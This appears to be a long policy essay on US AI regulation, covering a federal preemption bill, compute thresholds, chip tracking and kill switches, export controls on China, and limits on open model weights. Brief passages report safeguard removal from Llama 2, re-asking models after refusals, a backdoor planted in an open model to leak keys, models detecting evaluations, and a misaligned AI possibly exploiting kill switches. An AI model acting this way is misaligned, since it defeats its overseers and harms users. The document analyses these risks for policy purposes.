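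Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, wants one national standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his argument that conflicting state rules are especially costly for smaller businesses. That is a fair argument about AI laws in general, but it is weak when applied to this bill, which affects no business that trains models below 10^26 operations.

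Trahan has since moved towards the critics. On 19 November she released a summary of a revised bill under which more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The article noted ten days later that the full text was still unavailable. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

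The original bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July. It was still there in mid-September, when Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. On 22 November he still thought Congress could pass a bipartisan measure by the end of the year, according to Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026). Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would also leave stronger state laws in place.

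Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January will lapse. Democrats will then control both houses, which improves the prospects for a federal floor. However, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain while Republicans hold the White House.

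## Judging compute monitoring, chip tracking and customer checks

Disclosure and audit laws work only on developers that officials know about. A company that secretly trains a large model would not file reports or hire an auditor. Compute governance, the use of computing power to oversee or steer AI, could expose such a company through the hardware it needs.

### Why regulators look to chips

Chips are easier to control than anything else that goes into a model, according to Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. People can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, but two users cannot have the same computing power at the same time. The paper lists four useful properties:

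- Large clusters are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts and needs a large building with heavy cooling.
- Chips are excludable, because whoever holds them can keep others from using them.
- They are quantifiable, because inspectors can count them and look up how fast they run.
- Few firms make them. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that TSMC needs to produce the most advanced chips.

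These properties help much more with training than with use, because running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. Some dangerous work also needs little training compute. Sastry and colleagues report that researchers removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model, with $200 and a single chip. Compute governance therefore suits dangers from the largest general-purpose models and does little about dangers from small, specialized models.

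The paper openly discusses the risks to privacy and the concentration of power, although five of its 19 authors worked at OpenAI, a company that such rules would cover. Its authors warn that governments could use control over compute to infringe civil liberties, strengthen the powerful and entrench authoritarian regimes. They propose five limits. Governments should leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone, use methods that reveal as little information as possible, and apply these controls only to harms too large to repair afterwards. They should also review thresholds at least once a year and write safeguards into law, such as limits on what officials may ask for and a right to go to court.

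### What the state learns from each instrument

| Instrument | What the state learns | What it could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of large training runs | Who is training a very large model, and where | Press for delay, or choose a project to take over |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who rents large amounts of computing | Order a provider to cut a customer off |
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip, and where it should be | Trace, tax, ration or requisition hardware |
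| Location verification | Roughly where a chip is running | Investigate chips that have moved |
| Remote disabling | Whether a chip has a valid licence | Stop the chip wherever it is |

The United States briefly had compute monitoring. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and to share safety test results. Companies also had to report any cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100 chips at peak speed. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before that rule was final.

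A reporting duty gives officials no power to stop a training run, but they learn from the reports which company is ahead and by how much. That information would be valuable to competitors, foreign spies and any government thinking of taking over a project. Sastry and colleagues warn that even an official who moves to a rival company could take damaging knowledge along. The safest report is therefore a short one, because an agency deciding whether a run needs safety tests has to know its size, its location and whom to contact, but not the training method.

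Developers can fail to report, so officials need a second source. Cloud companies can provide one, because they bill by the chip-hour and know how much each customer uses. But they may not know who the customer really is. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks would have covered even free trial accounts, and providers would have had to check domestic customers too, because they cannot otherwise tell who is foreign. The Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule.

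A rule aimed at AI training can be much narrower. For example, checks that start at 10^26 operations would affect only large companies, because a run of that size costs over $100 million. The Commerce Department's interim rule of 16 November 2026 has a different purpose. Lau and colleagues describe it as closing a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. This rule also depends on providers knowing their customers.

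Customers can use shell companies to hide their identity. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommend software that searches corporate records for hidden owners, but note that its usefulness is limited by the quality of its data. They rate such checks as useful before a sale but useless for monitoring afterwards.

Identity checks could also grow into a de facto licensing regime. Sastry and colleagues suggest that cloud companies might require audit results before letting a developer use a large cluster. They would leave the decision to regulators, because providers earn money by approving customers. A developer refused a cluster on those terms is in the same position as one refused a licence, and should have the same published criteria, deadlines and right of appeal. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also build AI models, so a rule requiring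 them to ask customers about training plans would give them information about their rivals.

A chip registry would record the serial number, owner and approved location of each AI chip. Inspectors sent to check the registry can be fooled. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a cheaper test. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, would pick serial numbers at random and give owners a day or two to ship those chips to a nearby embassy.

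A complete registry would also show who has the means to build advanced AI. A government could use it to ration or seize computing power, and an enemy who stole it would have a list of targets. The registry can at least leave ordinary people out, because it only needs to cover AI chips for data centres. Sastry and colleagues estimate that these made up fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022.

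### Finding a chip by signal delay

Location verification tests whether a chip is at its registered location. Satellite positioning is a poor tool for this. Equipment costing about $200 can fake a GPS signal, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* adds that GPS signals often cannot get through data centre walls.

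The alternative is to time a reply from the chip. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends a message that only this chip can answer, using a secret key stored in its hardware. If the answer arrives 1 millisecond after the message was sent, the chip must be within 150 km, because light travels 300 km in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways. In optical fibre, signals travel about 200 km in a millisecond, a figure that a draft from the internet standards body IETF (2026) also uses, so the limit falls to about 100 km. Each further millisecond adds another 100 km to the limit.

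Suppose an owner claims that a chip is in Singapore, and a landmark server there receives the chip's reply within 1 millisecond. The chip could be across the border in Malaysia or Indonesia, but it cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because the round trip would take 26 milliseconds even over a perfectly straight fibre. The method is less useful for a data centre close to the border of a restricted country.

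*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that a chip's owner can delay a reply but cannot shorten the time the signal needs to travel. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is near, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away. Using landmarks on the public internet, the paper's tests located one chip to within 44 km and another to within 270 km. The landmarks were denser around the first chip.

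A regulator can get a tighter estimate of a chip's location by adding landmarks while still assuming that signals travel at the physical speed limit. Assuming normal internet speeds, which are slower, would also tighten the estimate, but IAPS warns that a smuggler could then use private fibre lines to make a chip seem closer than it is. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The system would not locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, and anyone who gained control of a landmark could falsify its measurements.

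Location checks reveal much less than the other instruments, since the timing of a chip's response doesn't show what the chip is computing. IAPS also says they allow no invasive, unilateral monitoring, because the owner chooses whether to prove where a chip is. That is true of a voluntary scheme, but the owner has little choice once the law treats a chip that doesn't respond as suspect.

### The Chip Security Act and kill switches

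Congress is close to making some form of chip tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. On 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The defence bill still has to pass, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

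An early version of the bill, published by the House Select Committee on China, required location verification within 180 days of enactment. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that the text has since become more flexible and accepts site inspections, sworn declarations or signals from the chip. In March 2026, a trade association that includes Nvidia called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor in the House, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

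Nvidia has since decided to make chip tracking compulsory for some customers, before Congress had passed any law on it. It will require some specialized cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which shows where chips are, so that the Commerce Department can audit them. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. A year earlier, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* had described the location feature as an optional update.

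The bill would help officials find a diverted chip, but not switch it off. Sastry and colleagues describe a way to do that, in which each chip would hold a digital licence that a regulator renews periodically. A chip whose licence had expired would slow down or stop. Foster plans to introduce a separate bill next year that would require such licences for advanced processors. Since Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI compute, whoever controlled licence renewals for those chips could shut down most AI services worldwide.

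Chip licences that expire unless renewed work better against smugglers than remote stop orders, but they are also easier for officials to abuse. If licences last 30 days, an official can stop every chip by failing to renew them for a month. If chips instead run until somebody sends a stop order, shutting them down requires a deliberate decision, which a court can examine. But a smuggler can block the order by disconnecting the chip from the internet.

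Nvidia summed up its opposition in August 2025 as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It argued that hackers could exploit a built-in off switch, and compared it to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US plan to give the government access to encrypted calls. That plan failed after a researcher found a flaw in the design. Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing the switch, because foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government can turn off, and China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned the company about possible backdoors. Its security argument is still a good one. Sastry and colleagues share it, and add that a misaligned AI system might also learn to use the switch.

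Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that it has nothing to do with kill switches, and one of them, the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, says the bill explicitly forbids them. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the law as requiring a kill switch, which would not stop a manufacturer from adding one or a later Congress from demanding one. IAPS, which favours location checks, lists disabling chips in restricted regions as a possible next step.

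Someone can consistently support location checks and oppose remote disabling, since locating a chip doesn't require the power to disable it. Someone who takes that position should ask for a clause that prohibits the Commerce Department from requiring or using an off switch. A future Congress could repeal the clause, but it would have to do so openly.

### The falling threshold

A compute threshold meant to catch a particular ability soon becomes outdated because algorithms improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. Halving every eight months is nearly a threefold fall each year.

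Suppose a model needs 10^26 operations today to gain some dangerous ability. If that requirement falls threefold each year, it will fall by a factor of 243 (3^5) in five years. If it falls sixfold each year, the factor will be 7,776 (6^5). The table assumes a 90-day training run and the same chip speed and rental price as in the earlier licensing example.

| | Operations needed | H100 chips | Power | Rental cost |
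|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 32,000 | 41 megawatts | $140 million |
| In five years, at threefold a year | 4 × 10^23 | 130 | 170 kilowatts | $570,000 |
| In five years, at sixfold a year | about 10^22 | 4 | 5 kilowatts | $18,000 |

The computer in the last row would fit in a cupboard and use about as much power as two electric kettles. Nobody can detect such a machine from outside or keep people from buying one, so chips would lose the properties that made them attractive to regulators. Better hardware would lower the cost further. If the amount of computing a dollar buys doubled every two years, the two future bills would be about $100,000 and $3,000.

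This table shows the compute needed to train the dangerous model falling. A regulator that kept lowering the threshold to match would soon be monitoring university laboratories and small firms, and eventually private individuals.

### When to raise a threshold or let it lapse

The right response depends on what the threshold is for. If the concern is that the most capable models will have abilities nobody has seen before, the threshold should rise with the compute used to train them. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months since 2010, or fourfold a year. A threshold that rose at that rate would reach about 10^29 in five years. It would cover only a few companies throughout, which would keep both the burden and the government's power small.

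Raising the threshold exempts older kinds of models from supervision, so officials should first have evidence that these models are safe. Several years of tests and wide use without a serious incident would be reasonable evidence, but wide use alone would not.

Raising the threshold makes no sense if the concern is a specific ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen. Lowering it works for a while. Under the threefold assumption, the dangerous run would still need about 1,200 chips after three years, a cluster that a cloud company would notice. Sastry and colleagues conclude that compute controls may influence when an ability spreads rather than whether it spreads, and they want governments to use the time to build defences.

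A threshold of this kind should lapse once people can download a model with the same ability, because a criminal then has no need to train one and the threshold no longer delays anyone. This could happen soon, since open-weight models are so close behind the best closed ones. The threshold should also lapse if enforcing it would mean inspecting small businesses and homes, unless the government can show that the remaining danger is grave enough to justify such searches and that they would work. For pathogens, screening orders for synthetic DNA would probably protect people better by then.

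Governments are slow to give up a threshold once they have set it. American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since the early 1970s. The figure stayed the same for half a century while prices rose about sevenfold, and banks came to file around 20 million reports a year. A compute threshold could become outdated in the same way, and much faster. Legislators can guard against this by making the threshold expire after two or three years and requiring officials to publish their evidence before they renew it.

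### Privacy and the small user

Critics of compute governance worry about privacy as well as power. Nearly every part of life now involves a computer, so records of what people compute could reveal their health, politics or unpublished work. Sastry and colleagues cite two critics, the policy analyst Adam Thierer and the AI researcher Jeremy Howard. Thierer defends "permissionless" innovation, which means letting people try new technology without asking officials first. Howard argued in 2023 that strict licensing and surveillance of AI would probably fail and would concentrate power.

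Identity checks pose the most immediate problem. Under a rule like the 2024 proposal, a dissident abroad renting a small American server for a website would have to prove their identity, and the provider would keep the record. American law gives such records limited protection. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that bank customers had no constitutional right to privacy in their bank's records about them. It has since protected some mobile phone location data, but officials can often get a customer's name and address from an internet company without a warrant.

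Defenders of compute governance usually reply that it concerns only industrial quantities of specialized chips. Sastry and colleagues add that new technology might let regulators learn whether a computation complied with the rules without seeing anything else. The reply is convincing for a threshold of 10^26 operations, which no individual can afford to reach, but it fails if regulators lower the threshold to four chips because a dangerous ability needs no more than that. A legislature that relies on this reply should therefore write the threshold into the statute and, as in the FRONTIER Act, let officials raise it but not lower it. The statute should also require the agency to warn Congress publicly when a dangerous ability is about to need less compute than the threshold.

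## Judging export controls on chips

Tracking chips matters most to a government that wants to keep them from some buyers. The United States has tried to do this since 2022 through export controls, which require sellers to get a licence before they send certain goods abroad. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so these rules let US officials decide how much computing power much of the world may buy, even though most of the people affected can't vote in US elections.

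### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) scores chips by "total processing performance" (TPP). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains TPP as twice the peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, times the bit length of the numbers involved. BIS counts the steps in trillions per second. An H100 performs about 495 trillion per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 2 × 495 × 16, or roughly 15,800. Exporting a data-centre chip to China requires a licence if the chip scores at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if the score is high for the chip's area.

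BIS also sorts countries into groups, and Group D:5 contains China, Russia, Iran and 19 others under American arms embargoes. Companies with headquarters or a parent company in these countries face the same limits wherever they take delivery. Officials review most of these export license applications under a "presumption of denial", which means they refuse unless the applicant gives a good reason to approve.

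The foreign direct product rule extends American law to goods that foreign companies make with American technology, software or equipment. TSMC, whose main factories are in Taiwan, relies on such equipment, so it needs American permission to make a powerful AI chip for a Chinese customer. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how BIS first expanded this rule in 2020 to cover any company making chips for Huawei.

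### How the rules changed

The October 2022 rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then reduced the speed of the links between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the slower versions to China. The Chinese company DeepSeek used one of these, the H800, for its language model. In October 2023 BIS replaced the link-speed test with one based on density. It also extended the licensing requirement to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from using middlemen, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

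The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have covered the whole world. It exempted 18 allies, capped what most other countries could buy, and kept the presumption of denial for China and other embargoed states. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists the allies, ten of which were members of the European Union. The other 17 members, including Poland, would have faced a cap. Approved companies from the favoured countries could build data centres abroad if they kept at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in those countries and put no more than 7 per cent in any other single country, such as India. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

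The US government then began selling China access to chips. In August 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, on terms that gave the government 15 per cent of the proceeds. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the stronger H200 to case-by-case review. American customers have priority, and China may receive no more than half as many chips as they do. A laboratory in the United States must also test the chips, which brings those made in Taiwan through American customs and lets the government collect a 25 per cent import tariff on them. BIS had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, but Lau and colleagues report that none had shipped by then and that Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments.

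Under the latest rule, in force since November 2026, a foreign data centre needs a licence to rent Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) of computing power, which is about 758 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

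Congress may soon tighten the rules further through the defence bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation newer than the H200, for at least 18 months, according to Eastland. Lau and colleagues describe an updated text that would make the ban permanent. The MATCH Act would have officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment sold to China and then impose American controls on the allies' companies. The Chip Security Act would add the location checks discussed earlier.

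| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2022 and 2023 chip limits for China and other embargoed countries | Law |
| American control of chips made abroad with American technology | Law |
| Case-by-case review of H200-class chips for China | Law since January 2026 |
| Limits on remote access, and licences for five more countries | Law since 19 November 2026; BIS is taking comments until 19 January |
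| Country tiers and caps of the diffusion rule | BIS never enforced them and repealed them on 19 November 2026 |
| AI OVERWATCH, MATCH and Chip Security Acts | Not law; congressional leaders have agreed to attach them to the defence bill |

### Whether the controls delay China

Supporters give three reasons for export controls on chips: to delay a rival, to keep dangerous capability scarce, and to gain a lead that developers could use for safety work. Evidence that the controls achieve one of these aims is often weak evidence that they achieve the others.

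Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, stated the first aim in December 2023. "No way are we going to let them catch up," she said of China, as quoted by the think tank CSIS (2025).

The controls clearly limit China's hardware. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, or roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents, while all other countries besides the United States share 18 per cent. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026 (Esposito and Sergi, 2026, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*). An H200 has the same total processing performance as an H100, so if the orders were genuine, one year's purchases would have more than doubled China's AI compute.

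Smuggling and domestic production fill only part of the gap. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece against the new bills, states without a source that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026. Even if each chip was as fast as an H100, a year at that rate would yield 1.1 million H100-equivalents, less than OpenAI alone was using in December 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes China's difficulty in making chips to its lack of advanced lithography machines, and projects that the American lead in AI supercomputers will last at least six more years.

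The controls have had a much smaller effect on models. Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months between 2023 and 2025, and, as noted earlier, the two countries' top models were nearly level by March 2026. China has stayed this close with about a seventh of America's compute. Nobody knows how close it would be without the controls, and a chip shortage may affect things that benchmarks don't measure, such as how many customers a company can serve. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo rather than money. The controls have probably delayed Chinese models, but so far by months rather than years.

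### Scarcity and the safety lead

Chip controls cannot keep a dangerous ability scarce once anyone can download a model that has it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that these controls cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights that already exist.

The controls may even encourage publication. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*) studied how often developers copied language-model projects on GitHub around major American policy announcements. Weekly copies rose by 0.143 per Chinese-linked project and by 0.012 per American one. They also found that Chinese research shifted towards methods that need less computing power. Such methods help anyone short of chips, including people a safety regulator would want to stop.

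That finding is suggestive but not conclusive. The difference is about one extra copy per project every eight weeks, and both countries' governments favoured open-source AI before the controls. Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to publish, since free models attract users. Still, anyone who defends chip controls as a way to keep dangerous models rare has to account for China's open models, which are among the best available to download.

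The hope that American developers will use a lead over China to work on safety has the least support, because other American companies can overtake a developer that pauses. Suppose an American developer is seven months ahead of its best Chinese rival but only two months ahead of another American company. It can pause for two months before the other American company overtakes it. Export controls might extend the seven months to ten, but they leave the two months unchanged. Using the rest of the lead would require a rule that binds all American developers, which the export controls do not include. The conditions for H200 sales concern American supply, military use and the screening of customers.

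The United States could instead trade controls for a safety agreement with China. So far it has traded them for other things. In July 2025 it lifted licence requirements on chip design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American companies. In November 2025, after trade talks, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended a rule that would have extended restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps that rule on hold until 10 January 2027. These deals, and the government's share of the H20 proceeds, show that the government already uses a security power for trade and revenue. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Constitution bars export taxes and that a statute forbids BIS to charge for licences.

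### Dependence on the supplier

Critics abroad object that the controls concentrate AI capability in one country and leave others dependent on it. China's premier, Li Qiang, warned in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. That month, President Lula of Brazil told the BRICS group of emerging economies that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries. In January, two European commissioners had responded to the diffusion rule by calling the EU an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. All of these critics have their own interests. China, for instance, restricts exports of gallium, germanium and rare earths to pressure other countries.

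Poorer countries have the fewest alternatives. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) divides the world into a "Compute North" with chips for training, a "Compute South" with chips only for running models, and a "Compute Desert" with neither. It argues that national strategies, training courses and legal reforms cannot produce a home-grown model without the hardware. Restricting access then pushes countries towards foreign cloud companies or towards suppliers outside Western rules.

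Building data centres at home does not necessarily end a country's dependence on the United States. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 48 per cent of them, weighted by investment. Close allies are also exposed. Britain's most powerful public AI computer, Isambard-AI, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips, roughly 0.3 per cent of OpenAI's capacity. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that repealing the diffusion rule left the underlying American legal powers intact, so a later administration could restore the caps.

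The November 2026 rule adds to this dependence. A Malaysian company now needs an American licence to build a data centre in Malaysia with advanced chips, but an American company building there only has to ensure that the chip sales are reported monthly. The rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so its text doesn't stop Chinese companies from renting computing power there. Both features favour American cloud companies, whatever BIS intended. If the concern is diversion to China, BIS could set the same security conditions for every buyer and exempt those who meet them.

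Some countries will respond to export controls by building their own chips. A former congressman writing in Townhall regrets voting in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions, because foreign manufacturers then marketed satellites free of American parts. The comparison is only partly apt, because Europe already had a capable satellite industry, while China still cannot make the most advanced lithography machines. China also adopted its plan to lead the world in chips in 2014, eight years before the main controls, though the controls may have made that plan more urgent.

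### If the alternative is an authoritarian lead

Defenders of the controls reply that power over AI will be concentrated anyway, and that an American lead is better than a Chinese one. The Chinese government faces no competitive elections or independent courts. Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, warned Congress that H200 sales would help China's military with nuclear weapons design, cyber warfare and AI surveillance. A government that uses AI to suppress dissent at home could sell the same tools to other rulers.

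This is a good reason to deny China large numbers of advanced chips. The orders for 2 million H200s suggest that the hardware gap could narrow quickly without controls. But the argument does not justify capping chip exports to Poland or favouring American companies in Brazil. It also assumes that American institutions will restrain whoever holds the lead, and those restraints are weak over chip exports. BIS can change its rules without prior public notice or comment. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the November rule appears to extend the agency's authority to foreign computing services, although BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover such services and had asked Congress for the power to regulate them.

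The AI OVERWATCH Act would improve matters at home by letting Congress block a licence through a joint resolution, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). But the president could veto the resolution, and Congress has never managed to block an arms sale under a similar procedure. The Act also would not give foreign buyers a way to contest a refusal.

### Chips in return for safety duties

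In 2024, Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI proposed a different bargain called "Chips for Peace". The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology under international safeguards. Member states would regulate frontier AI at home and share the benefits of safe systems, especially with countries that would otherwise gain little. They would also use tools such as chip export controls to keep non-members from undercutting these commitments.

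The diffusion rule was the closest official attempt, since it offered data centres easier access to chips if they met security conditions. But it placed no safety duties on American developers. The US government wrote the terms alone and abandoned them four months later. Countries under the caps were in effect subject to terms that it could change at any time.

O'Keefe's plan is fairer because the suppliers would have to regulate their own companies too. Whether it shares power depends on who decides disputes. If the United States can decide by itself that a member has broken the rules and stop deliveries, the member still depends on US permission for its chips. The nuclear precedent is a warning, since states without nuclear weapons have complained for decades that the five recognized powers neglected their own promise to pursue disarmament.

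A treaty could give members real power by letting them own their chips, without a remote off switch, and by letting a panel that is independent of the suppliers rule on violations. The suppliers would keep some leverage, because chips become outdated within a few years and members would want new ones. But a member could misuse the chips it already had. A country that received 20,000 H100s a year would have 40,000 after the second delivery. On the earlier assumptions, that is enough to complete a run of 10^26 operations in about ten weeks. Stopping the third delivery would not prevent that run, so the treaty would also need inspectors.

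## Judging limits on open model weights

Chip controls come too late once anyone can download a finished model, so some safety researchers want governments to limit the publication of weights. This proposal divides the two camps more sharply than any other, because publishing weights both spreads a capability and removes most controls on it.

### What publication changes

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and banned their accounts. A developer that publishes weights permanently loses the ability to detect misuse this way, ban users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

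Safeguards built into the model offer little protection. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers simply asked again. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, helped British and American government testers write exploits (code that uses a software flaw to break into a system) and did not object, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

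Strangers can also tamper with copies of open-weight models. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes how the security firm ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in an Alibaba model. When triggered, the altered model leaked a project's passwords and keys.

The benefits of open weights also come from the developer's loss of control. Users can run an open model privately, adapt it, and rely on it without worrying that the developer will change or withdraw it. The developer's inability to cut off criminals also keeps it from cutting off a newspaper or a foreign hospital.

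### Four kinds of limit

| Limit | How it works | Who gains power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban above a threshold | Nobody may publish a model trained with more than a set amount of compute | Officials who set the threshold, and sellers of closed models | Compute is a poor guide to danger |
| Staged release | The developer offers an API first and publishes weights later if no serious problem appears | The developer, or an agency that sets the timetable | The last stage is still irreversible |
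| Testing first | Testers strip out the safeguards and measure what the model can do | Testers, and whoever sets the pass mark | Tests can miss abilities |
| Liability | The developer pays for harm that others do with its model | Courts and insurers | No company could pay for a pandemic, and foreign developers may be out of reach |

A ban on open weights above a compute threshold would currently miss most of the models it is meant to cover. Epoch AI estimates that eight open-weight models released between May 2025 and January 2026 by DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI, Z.ai and Moonshot each took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 operations to train, so even the 10^25 trigger in the Sanders–Casar bill would not have covered them. A threshold of 10^24 would, but it would also cover training runs that cost as little as $1.4 million or so on the earlier cost assumptions, which many small companies and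 some universities can afford.

Testing is better targeted, provided that testers examine the model as an attacker could modify it. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in 2025, it retrained the larger one to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. It concluded that even this version was weaker than its closed o3 model. Such tests are getting harder to trust because frontier models increasingly detect when they are being tested, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes.

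US limits on open weights would also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but still wants any licensing regime to include free-speech protections.

### The open-source and libertarian case

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, starts from the premise that nobody can make a general-purpose model incapable of harm, just as nobody can make a computer or a pen that way. A government that insists on safe models would therefore have to limit the public to a narrow service rather than the models themselves. Company insiders would still have full access and could use the model to build its successor faster than outsiders could.

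Howard argues that if AI becomes very powerful, everyone who wants power will try to get access to it by theft, by bribery or by spending $100 million on a model of their own. He concludes that restricting access would leave the technology with large companies, governments and criminals, while everyone else would lack the means to defend themselves. He would rather regulate high-risk uses, protect sensitive facilities such as chemical laboratories, and require people to disclose when they connect AI to such facilities.

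His argument about power is persuasive and gets stronger as AI becomes more capable, but his argument about danger is weaker. He is probably right that most people would use full access to create and protect, but that does not help if a few attackers can do more damage than everyone else can prevent. He also argues that developing a model cannot be harmful, because models do nothing until somebody uses them. But the Hugging Face breach happened during OpenAI's internal testing, so rules that apply only to products and their users would have come too late.

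The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) uses the economist Bruce Yandle's story of "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists supported Prohibition because they thought alcohol was wicked, and bootleggers supported it because they sold alcohol illegally. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are executives who want "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" (quoted in Fudzilla, 2023). This version of the capture argument leaves open whether the danger is real, since a bootlegger can profit from a true warning. To deny the danger, Andreessen argues separately that AI is a machine and will no more come alive than a toaster. That does not address misuse, and people could lose control of a machine that is not alive if it is capable and pursues the wrong goal. Andreessen also has a financial interest in how AI is regulated, since his firm invests in AI start-ups.

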